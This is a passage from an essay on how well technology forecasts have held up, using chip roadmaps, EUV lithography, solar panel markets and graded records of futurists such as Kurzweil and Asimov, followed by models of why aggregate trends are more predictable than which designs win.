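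The short-range forecasts were much more accurate. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* reported that chipmakers were reaching the 2.1 GHz that the roadmap's 1999 edition had forecast for 2001. But a few years later, TU Wien's *CPU clock speed* notes, faster versions of older chips were still coming out long after the next generation had arrived, apparently because the new generation was slow to deliver its extra speed. By 2006, Keast was showing a graph in which processor speed had stalled for the first time in 35 years.

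Intel had designed its Pentium 4 line for very high clock speeds. In 2004 it cancelled the planned successor and a 4 GHz version, and moved to processors with several cores, each a complete processor running at a moderate speed. Some of the roadmap's writers had expected this change. Kahng's talk described multicore processors and noted that using more cores at a lower frequency would save power. The roadmap was right about the design, but its numerical forecast was badly wrong.

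Clock speed is a single number with a long, smooth history, yet extrapolating it failed by a factor of seven. This is a problem for the view that trends are predictable and only paths are not. A defender of that view could reasonably call clock speed a design detail, since buyers want computing done and additional cores can partly replace a faster clock. But few people would have said so in 2000, when sellers advertised computers by the gigahertz.

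### Printing finer lines

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography, in which light passes through or reflects off a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. A rough formula gives the finest pattern that one exposure can print:

half-pitch = k × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and can't go below 0.25.

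Around 2000 the best machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), and the industry planned to move to shorter wavelengths, first 157 nm and then extreme ultraviolet (EUV), at about 13.5 nm. Nanowerk's *The long and tortuous path of EUV lithography to full production* (2014) reports that engineers universally considered 193 nm light inadequate for features much below 100 nm. The timetable that Kahng presented does not include 193 nm light after the 2004 generation. For 2007 it lists 157 nm, EUV and several methods using electrons, ions or X-rays as options, and one of its entries for 2016 is "Innovation".

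Immersion lithography, which kept 193 nm light in use for another 15 years, does not appear in that timetable. It puts water between the lens and the wafer, which allows a higher aperture. With k at 0.28, a 193 nm machine working in air with an aperture of 0.93 prints a half-pitch of about 58 nm. A 157 nm machine with the same aperture would print 47 nm, but a 193 nm machine with water and an aperture of 1.35 prints 40 nm. Immersion also avoided the calcium fluoride lenses that 157 nm light required. Kahng had listed the yield, cost and quality of that material among the main difficulties. The industry abandoned 157 nm, and the companies that had developed equipment and materials for it lost their market.

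For finer lines, chipmakers turned to multiple patterning, in which they print some of the lines and then add others between them in further steps. SemiWiki put the minimum line spacing for immersion at about 80 nm with one exposure and about 50 nm with two. Every extra exposure made the chips more expensive, so the industry still wanted EUV.

The expected date for EUV kept changing. The table compares forecasts from Nanowerk, SemiWiki and Kahng's talk with 2019, the year Yen's *EUV lithography* gives for the technology's entry into high-volume production.

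| Date of forecast | Expected start of EUV production | Years too early |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | 2005 or 2006 | 13 or 14 |
| 2001 | 2007 at the earliest | 12 |
| 2003 | 2009 | 10 |
| 2005 | 2011 | 8 |
| 2006 | 2013 | 6 |
| 2014 | 2016 | 3 |

For about a decade, people kept predicting that extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography was six to eight years away. Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air, so the machine needs a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, which leaves about 6% after eight mirrors, so the source has to be extremely bright. In 2014 Nanowerk put the source's power at 10 to 15 watts, while mass production needed at least 100 watts. By then companies and governments had spent $15 billion to $20 billion on EUV.

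Paul McLellan, who wrote the SemiWiki article, drew the opposite lesson from these delays and predicted that EUV would never make economic sense. He was wrong too, since EUV now prints the most advanced chips. But according to IEEE's roadmap, the first generation of chips made with EUV, which the industry labels "7 nm", also had versions made with immersion lithography.

The overall shrinkage was much more predictable than the method. The 2001 roadmap projected a half-pitch (a measure of line spacing) of 22 nm for memory chips in 2016, with each three-year generation reducing it to 0.7 of its former size. At that rate, it would reach about 17 nm in 2018, close to the 18 nm that IEEE's roadmap lists for that year. But the 2001 edition also projected that the gate of a processor's transistors (the part that turns the current on and off) would shrink to 9 nm by 2016, and IEEE's roadmap lists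 more than twice that, 20 nm, for 2018.

New transistor designs helped make up for the longer gates, and the roadmap predicted some of them. One was the FinFET, in which the current flows through an upright fin. The 2001 edition suggested that such designs might enter production by about 2007, but Intel did not begin selling chips with them until 2012. The roadmap also predicted that a new insulating material would reduce leakage and would be used first in chips for portable devices, around 2005. Intel introduced the material in 2007, in fast processors for desktops and servers.

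### Whether the roadmap was a prediction

The roadmap's writers could object that they never meant many of these figures as predictions. The introduction to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) describes the figures as targets set "in the spirit of a challenge" and warns that it would be a serious mistake to treat every number as certain to come true, although the foreword says that the document "predicts the main trends". Red cells in the tables marked requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. The writers listed printing methods only as illustrations and expressly declined to pick the most likely solution.

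The clock-speed figures support this defence. Kahng's later account, *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, explains why the 2007 edition kept forecasting 8% growth when real clock speeds were visibly flattening. The group feared that a forecast of no growth would stall work on transistors and circuits that other products needed. To fit 8% growth under the power limit, the group also had to assume that chips would do 5% less switching each year, an assumption Kahng calls "magic". Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008) describes that edition's transistor projections as "driven by meeting key targets".

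So the 28.8 GHz figure is weak evidence about how well engineers can forecast, but better evidence about what happens to people who rely on such figures. The roadmap was meant to guide investment, and a supplier who built for a target that the industry then missed lost money whether or not anyone had called the target a prediction.

Anyone who excuses the misses because the figures were targets should also give less credit for the hits, because the figures for transistor counts and line spacing were targets too. The 2001 edition alone involved 839 experts, whose purpose was to keep the industry on Moore's law, and their effort surely explains some of that law's accuracy. But effort wasn't enough on its own, since the industry missed the clock speed targets set by the same experts.

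The EUV dates are harder to excuse. Intel had EUV in its own timetable, and in 2014 the chief executive of ASML, the main company developing the machines, said EUV would be ready in two years. ASML had reasons to sound confident about a machine it was selling, but its customers were planning around those dates.

### Thin film and the price of silicon

Most solar panels contain slices of highly purified crystalline silicon. Thin-film panels instead have a layer of light-absorbing material, at most a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, on glass or another backing. The main types in the 2000s used cadmium telluride, amorphous silicon, or a compound of copper, indium, gallium and selenium called CIGS.

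Thin film looked like the future in 2008 because purified silicon, or polysilicon, had become scarce. Demand from solar manufacturers had outgrown the supply they once shared with the chip industry, and new refineries take years to build. The open-market price rose above $400 a kilogram. Panels then used roughly 8 grams of silicon per watt, so at $400 the silicon alone cost $3.20 per watt. Most large manufacturers paid less under long-term contracts, but a design that needed almost no polysilicon was still appealing.

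*Thin film to take 28% of PV market by 2012* (Semiconductor Today, 2008) reported a July 2008 forecast by the consultancy Lux Research that thin film would reach that share of the solar market. Lux gave sensible reasons. Cadmium telluride panels cost less than a third as much to make as crystalline ones, and equipment suppliers such as Applied Materials were selling complete factory lines for amorphous silicon, with promised initial production costs half those of crystalline panels. A year later the research firm iSuppli forecast a 31% share by 2013, up from 14% in 2008, according to Solar Industry. iSuppli measured market share in watts, while Lux measured it in sales revenue. At the prices iSuppli expected for 2010 ($1.40 per watt for thin film and $2.00 for crystalline), 28% of revenue would be about 36% of watts.

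The forecasts looked good for a short time. *How thin-film can seize the opportunity to stage a comeback*, in the trade publication Recharge, reported that thin film's share reached nearly 20% in 2009 but had fallen below 10% by about 2012. New polysilicon refineries had opened, and by the end of 2011 polysilicon cost around $30 a kilogram, or only $0.24 per watt at 8 grams per watt. Crystalline manufacturers had also expanded so quickly that they produced far more panels than they could sell at a profit.

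John West of the research firm VLSI Research told Recharge that this glut had distorted the market. By his figures, crystalline manufacturers lost as much as $5 billion on $30 billion of sales in 2011, and prices were about 15% below a sustainable level. He gave thin film a year or so to catch up, and the head of an equipment company that had just bought CIGS technology expected a recovery within two or three years. Thin film did not recover. In 2025, crystalline silicon had about 98% of the market, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. Modules sold that year for about $0.09 per watt, a tenth of what First Solar, the most successful thin-film company, spent to make a watt in 2009. Crystalline silicon's lead has lasted for more than a decade, which is too long for a temporary glut to explain.

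The analysts had identified the reason thin film lost. iSuppli noted that crystalline manufacturers had more money and kept spending it on factories and research. It expected them to close part of the price gap but underestimated how far they would get. Lux was also right that most of the roughly 100 companies developing thin film would fail, and that those working on CIGS would have an especially hard time.

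Solyndra, a Californian company founded in 2005, was one of those developers. It coated glass tubes with CIGS to catch light from every direction, including light reflected off a white roof. The tubes needed no polysilicon and were quick to install because wind passed between them. But they were expensive to make, and the plan depended on conventional panels staying expensive too. In 2009 the US government guaranteed a loan of $535 million for a new factory. Solyndra went bankrupt in September 2011, after panel prices had collapsed. Taxpayers lost most of the money, and private investors lost even more. The company was right that people would buy far more solar panels, but it failed because they bought a different design.

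Larger firms made the same bet and could absorb the loss. Both forecasts cited Applied Materials' factory lines as a reason to expect growth, but the company stopped selling them in 2010. First Solar survived, partly because it built large power plants that used its own panels.

### From PERC to TOPCon

A persistence forecast, which assumes that the leading design will keep leading, would have been more accurate than Lux's and iSuppli's forecasts, but wrong about the design of the silicon cell itself. In the early 2020s, most new panels used PERC cells, which have an extra layer on the back that reflects light into the silicon and reduces the loss of electric charge. TOPCon cells put an extremely thin layer of oxide between the silicon and its metal contacts, where much of the remaining loss occurs. TOPCon's share rose from 30% to 70% in 2024, according to *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications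 2025* (de l'Épine, 2025). TaiyangNews puts PERC's share at about 14% in 2025 and reports that the industry expects PERC to disappear within a decade.

PERC was approaching its practical efficiency limit, and manufacturers could convert many existing production lines to TOPCon by adding a few steps. Panel buyers would barely have noticed the change, but owners whose PERC factories were too old to convert had to write those factories off.

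Panel prices kept falling through all of this, and the decline even accelerated. TaiyangNews reports that the price has fallen by 26% with each doubling of cumulative shipments since 1976, but by about 41% per doubling since 2006. The industry's roadmap now forecasts that in 2036 TOPCon will have around half of the market, cells with all their contacts on the back up to 28%, and tandem cells, which stack a second light-absorbing material on the silicon, more than 17%. Given the last few years, these forecast shares are much less reliable than a forecast that panels will keep getting cheaper.

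### How much solar the world would build

Official forecasts of solar deployment were worse than the forecasts about thin film, even though they predicted total capacity rather than the success of one technology. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected about 244 GW by 2030, which implied adding an average of about 10.5 GW a year. The world passed 244 GW in 2016. By the end of 2024 it had 2,261 GW, according to de l'Épine, more than nine times the projection for 2030. In 2024 the world installed an average of more than 10.5 GW a week.

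The agency can answer that its main scenario, like the chip roadmap, wasn't a prediction. The scenario assumed that governments would keep their existing policies and add no new ones. Governments then introduced large subsidies, China built a huge manufacturing industry, and panels became far cheaper than the energy models allowed. But many people read the scenario as a forecast. The German power company RWE reported its first annual loss in more than 60 years for 2013, and its chief executive admitted that it had entered the renewables market late, possibly too late.

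A simple extrapolation would have been much more accurate. Solar capacity grew by roughly 38% a year between 2000 and 2009. Extending that rate to the end of 2024 gives about 2,800 GW, about a quarter too high. This success should not be overstated, since the same rate gives almost 20,000 GW by 2030, and growth is already slower than that. Still, the original forecast missed because it replaced the trend with an assumption about policy.

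| Subject | What held | What failed | Who lost by betting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor counts | Doubling about every two years until 2020 | The same pace on a single die since then; charge-coupled memory | Makers of charge-coupled memory |
| Clock speed | The 1999 roadmap's figure for 2001 | The 2001 roadmap's 28.8 GHz for 2016 | Intel, with the cancelled successor to the Pentium 4 |
| Lithography | Line spacing in memory chips | 157 nm light; every early date for EUV | Suppliers of 157 nm equipment and materials |
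| Solar material | Falling module prices | Thin film at 28% to 31% of the market | Solyndra, its investors and US taxpayers |
| Silicon cell design | The lead of crystalline silicon | The lead of PERC | Owners of PERC factories they couldn't convert |
| Solar deployment | Rapid growth at close to its earlier rate | 244 GW by 2030 | Power companies that entered the market late, such as RWE |

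## What graded lists of past predictions show

Chips and solar panels are only two industries, and anyone who picks examples in hindsight can pick ones that fit. Graded lists reduce this problem because the graders try to mark every prediction in a book or body of writing, including forgotten ones. But their rules differ so much that Kurzweil's score ranges from 7% to 94%, depending on the grader.

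### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel of experts graded the list.

In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight judges independently gave each forecast a mark from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), with 2 for "Okay" and 3 for "Not Yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% did. The rule was fairly strict, since a forecast with seven marks of 2 and one 3 would fail with an average of 2.125.

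Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, in which they meant only that most of the items had a good chance. He rejects it because the book then lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener call even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of 83%, so every item on the main list should have been likelier than that. Even if they had meant 70%, they would have been badly overconfident.

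Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, but no more than about half in any of the other eight fields. Albright attributes this gap to the sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communication already had in 1967. The gap is some of the best evidence that a strong trend also helps people predict particular innovations, though the sample is small, with 100 forecasts across nine fields, or about 11 per field. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they couldn't explain why from their data.

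The wording may partly explain this. Two of the four best-rated forecasts were "Pervasive business use of computers" and cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". The first names no design or manufacturer, and the second lists three possible designs without committing to any of them. Anyone who expected costs to keep falling could have made both. Among the four worst were human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives, each of which depended on a particular technique working and on people accepting it. Kahn and Wiener had written that broad trends over long periods are much easier to spot and extend than a complicated series of one-off events.

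### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie, reports how Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009. Of 108 predictions, Kurzweil called 89 entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years.

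Stuart Armstrong split the same material into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) reports the results from nine direct volunteers and a second group recruited through the website Youtopia. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that 52% of those ratings were flatly "false".

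Dan Luu, a programmer, gave the harshest grades. He assessed a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia. One of Kurzweil's business partners had cited that list as evidence of 86% accuracy.

| Grader | Predictions | Marked right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | 105 for 2019 | About a quarter |
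| Luu | 59, for dates from 1985 to 2019 | 7% |

The volunteers' figures are shares of all ratings and include ratings of "weakly true". In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) called Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 surprisingly good but his assessment of them very inaccurate.

Kurzweil got his high score by interpreting his predictions generously. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009, and he insisted that many if not most chips were already three-dimensional. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey that expected such chips to have about 25% of the memory market by 2015, and only about 6% of the rest of the chip market. Kurzweil also defended a prediction about displays built into eyeglasses by saying that some existed and that he had never said they would be common, a standard that a single prototype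 would meet.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 scored clearly worse than those for 2009. The longer horizon is one likely reason, but he also predicted stranger things for 2019, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. Some of his predictions were also off by more than a few years. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. Luu notes that by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, a delay of 18 years after only 15 had passed.

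### Three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who weren't famous for being right, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' published nonfiction, and paid contractors to help score the predictions as correct, incorrect, or "ambiguous or near miss".

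Arb also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. The table leaves out the ambiguous cases and near misses, as Karnofsky does. The last column is the first minus the second.

| Writer | All predictions right | Technical capability | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
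| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Together | 171 of 389 (44%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers predicted what machines would be able to do more accurately than what people would do with them. This suggests that how a technology comes into use is harder to predict than its capabilities, although "culture" covers more than how products spread, and the difference in accuracy is modest for Clarke.

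The scores are much weaker evidence about timing. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky then counted only predictions with a horizon of at least 30 years. An undated prediction can come true in any decade, so this test was easier than the one Kurzweil faced.

### Methods and horizons

Fye and colleagues compared forecasts by nine attributes and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Carie Mullins, a coauthor, had written a related report for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), that report's main result was that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than opinion did. So extrapolation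 seems to help with some path claims as well as totals, at least when the event depends on a quantity someone has been measuring.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This is surprising because the dates predicted by Kurzweil and for EUV lithography were nearly all too early. If the finding holds generally, a planner can't correct a forecast just by adding five years. But an event that never happens has no date to compare with the forecast, so a count of early and late arrivals may miss the most overoptimistic forecasts.

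These results deserve some caution. Muehlhauser, who later paid for a follow-up by Mullins, was not convinced by the random-guess baselines in either study. His survey of similar gradings also includes Kott and Perconti (2018), on military technology. Karnofsky cites overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37% from two papers in that survey, but notes that such numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

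There is also little evidence on how accuracy changes with the time horizon of a prediction. Muehlhauser checked the scores reported in Tetlock's work and found that accuracy dropped less over longer horizons than he had assumed. People often cite that work as showing that expert predictions decline towards chance after about five years. Most of Tetlock's questions were also about politics and economics rather than technology.

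### Fifteen predictions by kind of path claim

None of these graders sorted predictions by the kinds of path claim that matter here, so the next table does this for fifteen predictions. This illustrative sample favours predictions with a clear verdict and covers every kind of claim, so its overall hit rate doesn't measure how accurate predictions are in general. Albright's panel graded the predictions by Kahn and Wiener, Arb graded those by Asimov and Clarke, and Luu graded the rest.

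| Kind of claim | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Asimov, 1964, for 2014: "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars" | Right |
| Timing | Clarke, 1949, for 1983: "robot explorers dotted all over Mars" | Wrong |
| Timing | Kahn and Wiener, 1967, for 2000: "Human hibernation for relatively extensive periods" | Wrong |
| Timing | Kurzweil, for the early 2000s: "Translating telephones" | Wrong |
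| Design | Clarke, 1964, for 2000: satellites will allow "instant contact with each other wherever we may be" | Right |
| Design | Asimov, 1964, for 2014: ground vehicles will travel "a foot or two off the ground" | Wrong |
| Design | The physicist Michio Kaku, 1997: printing chips below 100 nm will require "X-rays or electrons" | Wrong |
| Leading actor | The business author Patrick Dixon, 1998: firms with "20 or fewer employees" will create most new wealth | Wrong |
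| Leading actor | Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, 2007: the iPhone has no chance of "any significant market share" | Wrong |
| Route into use | Kahn and Wiener, 1967, for 2000: "Pervasive business use of computers" | Right |
| Route into use | Kahn and Wiener, 1967, for 2000: nuclear explosives "for excavation and mining" | Wrong |
| Route into use | Asimov, 1964, for 2014: phone screens for "studying documents and photographs" | Right |
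| Route into use | Dixon, 1998, for 2005: homes will have a huge number of phone lines | Wrong |
| Shape of change | Kurzweil, 2001, for 2011: medicine will be "adding more than a year every year" to lives | Wrong |
| Shape of change | Kaku, 1997, for 2020: "the fabled Age of Silicon will end" | Wrong |

The misses are spread across several kinds of prediction rather than concentrated in timing and route into use. Three of the four claims about timing failed, as did two of the four about use, two of the three about design, and all four about actors and shape. Graded lists contain few predictions about who will lead, and Ballmer's remark comes from Luu's commentary rather than from a scored list. Arb's much larger sample is better evidence that use is hard to predict, but nothing comparable exists for the other kinds of prediction.

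Sorting the misses also takes some judgement. Almost any failed prediction with a date counts as a timing error if the technology arrives later, as translating telephones did. The predictions of hovering cars and houses full of phone lines were wrong in a different way, because people kept driving cars with wheels and bought mobile phones.

Arb marked Clarke correct on instant contact, but he expected it to come through satellites, and most calls now travel through cables and ground-based masts. Dixon was roughly right about the trend, since phone lines did get cheaper, but wrong about the outcome, because households didn't want many of them. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, gives a similar example from Kahn and Wiener. Automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible by then, but shoppers didn't want them.

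Trend forecasts failed in these books too. Kay, an economist, points out that someone in 1966 who extended the past pace of progress in transport, new materials and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only area where they would have expected too little. Luu finds the same problem in Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), which named several trends as important, including the speed of travel, just as they were about to stop.

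### Karnofsky against Luu

Karnofsky concludes that the record of futurists is fine and Luu concludes that it is bad, but they mostly reviewed different people. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and could calculate a meaningful score for only three (7% for Kurzweil, 3% for Kaku and 10% for Dixon). The others' predictions were too vague, or too few of them had come due. Kurzweil is the only forecaster in both reviews, and Karnofsky calls his record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

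Luu and Karnofsky also grade differently. Luu requires every part of a prediction to be true. Kurzweil predicted that people in 2009 would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu marks this wrong because only the book-sized computers came true. Luu counts near misses as wrong, while Karnofsky leaves them out. Luu also does not score statements that something "may" happen. For Kurzweil, Karnofsky counts predictions graded "weakly true" as successes.

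Arb's scores fall when adjusted towards Luu's rules. Arb put 69 of the 458 predictions into a single category for near misses and ambiguous cases. Counting all 69 as misses lowers the writers' combined score from 44% to 37%. Luu would also exclude some of Arb's hits as too vague to grade. If half of the hits were excluded (an invented figure, and probably a harsh one), the score would fall further to 86 out of 373, or 23%, which is still more than twice Dixon's. Luu accepts that the three writers did much better than the Wikipedia futurists even under strict grading.

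Luu's treatment of Kurzweil's 2019 predictions is less fair. Luu averages the volunteers' ratings for each prediction and finds that only 3 of the 105 round to "true". But only 32 round to "false", and the other 70 fall in between, because a few dissenting volunteers are enough to pull an average towards the middle. The 3% figure reflects disagreement among the volunteers as much as Kurzweil's accuracy. His record for 2019 is poor by either method, but not as poor as 3% suggests.

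The grading rules explain part of the dispute, and the choice of forecasters explains much of the rest. The remaining disagreement is about how hard the predictions were. Karnofsky admits that he has no numerical benchmark for "fine". Arb's scorers rated difficulty by guessing how far each prediction departed from conventional wisdom at the time. On the harder predictions, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17. Several of Heinlein's successes were easy claims, such as that nobody would invent time travel. Luu likewise complains that Kurzweil's correct predictions included easy ones, such as continued economic growth without a global collapse.

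A higher score also doesn't always mean more useful predictions. Luu reports that the economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 of 23 public bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people with extreme views. Someone who bets this way will rarely be wrong, but will never warn of a big change until it is nearly certain. The programmer Steve Yegge scored only about 50% on nine predictions from 2004, but they gave a fairly good picture of where software was going. Luu credits Yegge's deep knowledge of the field, but admits to picking the accurate forecasters from memory, which biases the comparison. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since Ballmer predicted badly while running one of the best-informed companies in the world.

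Karnofsky cares about the record because he wants people to take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. He argues that the three writers were guessing casually, while recent forecasters have spent thousands of hours on evidence and trained themselves to state probabilities. Luu replies that probabilities add nothing when the main input is a guess. In one model that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing gets after 2025, and Luu thinks the modellers had little basis for the price drop they chose.

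Despite this harshness, Luu doesn't think long-range forecasting is hopeless. In 1980 a person could reasonably have guessed that computers would keep getting smaller and faster until a handheld one outperformed that decade's supercomputers. Luu considers this much easier than predicting the Arab Spring, which a series of coincidences set off. But forecasting a trend still requires understanding what drives it. Around 2000, futurists were citing Moore's law to promise ever-faster computers, while undergraduate courses were already teaching why the gains were about to slow.

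## Why totals are easier to predict than the methods behind them

A trend that nobody can explain might stop at any time, so it helps to know what kept past trends going. Trends continue because engineers replace methods that stall, many small improvements average out, and companies invest towards the same targets. Early accidents can make the path unpredictable by deciding which design wins, while the market as a whole grows at much the same rate.

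### Replacing a method that stalls

A single method usually follows an S-curve and slows as it nears its limits. If another method takes over in time, the total can keep rising at a steady rate. Branwen's *Technology Forecasting* suggests that any exponential trend may be a stack of such curves. For example, vacuum tubes could only shrink so far, but transistors replaced them and then went through several designs of their own. HPCwire reported that the chip industry's final international roadmap listed four in order (bipolar, PMOS, NMOS and CMOS) and criticized outsiders for repeatedly mistaking the end of one method for the end of Moore's law.

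Suppose engineers are trying ten independent approaches to a goal, and each has a 30% chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. If only one successful approach comes to dominate the market, and all ten are equally likely to be the winner, each has only a 9.7% chance of winning.

| Number of approaches | At least one succeeds | A named approach wins | At least one succeeds, with a 20% chance of a common obstacle |
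|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| 2 | 51% | 26% | 41% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% | 67% |
| 10 | 97% | 9.7% | 78% |

As more approaches are tried, it becomes more likely that at least one will succeed but harder to predict which. But the calculation depends heavily on the approaches succeeding or failing independently. If there is a 20% chance of an obstacle that blocks every approach, the chance of success falls from 97% to 78%, and adding another ten approaches would raise it only to just under 80%.

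Branwen's examples include the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which pursued several difficult methods in parallel because only one had to work. These are famous successes with enormous budgets, so they show that the strategy can work, but not how often it does. Most companies can't afford to fund ten approaches at once.

The replacement also has to arrive in time. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, but once in 40 years growth stops for four years because the next method is late. The quantity ends up at a quarter of its forecast level, though its average doubling time only rises from 2 years to 2.2. The gap would be easy to miss on a long chart, but it could bankrupt a company that had counted on growth during those four years.

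A new method can also keep the measured trend going without the benefits people valued. Tom Conte, who co-led an IEEE project on the future of computing, said that since 2005 the industry had been getting more transistors, "but they're really not all that much better".

### Averaging many small improvements

Totals can also be steady because they add up many parts. Suppose a product has 100 parts of equal cost, and the cost of each varies independently by about 20% around its trend. The total varies by only about 2%, because the costs above trend and the costs below it mostly cancel out. If one part accounts for half the cost, the total varies by about 10%.

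McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a model of how such parts improve. Each attempt at innovation has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find every component whose cost it affects, including itself.
3. Draw new costs for all of them at random.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

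If a technology has a single component and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost at random, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the draw beats the current cost c with probability c. A successful draw halves the cost on average, so the expected fall per attempt is c²/2. That is 0.125 at a cost of 0.5, but only 0.00125 at a cost of 0.05. Improvements become rarer as the cost falls, and the average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t).

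When each component affects d components, cost eventually falls in proportion to

t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. This has the same form as Wright's law if the number of attempts grows in proportion to production. If γd is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a common figure in real data. A higher d slows progress because more components have to improve together, while the number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate.

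Progress is less steady when some components are harder to improve than others. In one simulated design with seven components, four shared the slowest rate of improvement, and the total cost fell fairly smoothly. In another, one component improved more slowly than the rest and came to dominate the cost. The total then barely changed for long periods and dropped sharply whenever that component improved.

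McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that real engineers don't search at random and often change how the parts of a design connect, which the model holds fixed. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that such models leave out the exchange between science and technology. The predicted rates are also hard to test because nobody has a good independent way to measure γ. The model offers a plausible explanation for why some trends are smooth, but it is not strong evidence that the explanation is correct.

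Averaging also doesn't make a total more predictable when the same shock hits every part. An oil crisis can raise the cost of plastics, glass and transport at once, and the total then varies about as much as its parts do.

### Investing towards the same target

A chipmaker can't print finer lines until several suppliers have the machines, masks and chemicals ready, and a supplier that finishes years before the others earns nothing for being early. With a public target, they all know when to be ready. The target also puts pressure on each chipmaker, which expects its rivals to meet it and doesn't want to fall behind.

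The US Semiconductor Industry Association started the first chip roadmap in 1993, and the last international one was the 2015 edition. According to HPCwire, that edition's targets for every two to three years included halving a circuit's area, halving the energy per switch and cutting the cost of a finished chip by 35% to 40%. Because targets like these specify the result and leave the method open, they make the total more predictable but not the design.

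It is hard to tell how much of the trend the roadmap caused. The steady growth in transistor counts began decades before 1993, although Moore's forecasts may have served as informal targets in those years. The growth also continued after the roadmap's final edition, but by then IEEE had started a successor. The industry missed the roadmap's clock speed targets, so setting a target was not always enough.

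### Early accidents and lock-in

Path dependence means that early, partly accidental events determine which of several possible outcomes becomes permanent. A standard illustration is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with another of the same colour.

After 100 draws the urn always holds 102 balls, but the number of blue balls is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 101. With two draws, for example, the chance of drawing blue twice is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of drawing red twice is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Hand explains in *History Matters*, an introduction to these models for economics students, that the numbers are equally likely only when the urn starts with one ball of each colour and gains one per draw.

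The share of blue balls eventually settles down, but nobody can know in advance at what level, and the early draws affect it most. The colour of the first ball drawn has a 75% chance of ending up with the majority. If nine of the 12 balls are blue after ten draws, the chance that blue keeps its majority is about 97%. So in a market like this, guessing that today's leader will stay ahead is risky at the start and quite safe later.

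However, the urn doesn't explain why totals are predictable, because its rules fix the total by adding one ball per draw. It shows only that a total can be perfectly regular while the shares are very unpredictable. In a real market, the winning design can also affect the total, since a poor design may attract fewer buyers or improve more slowly.

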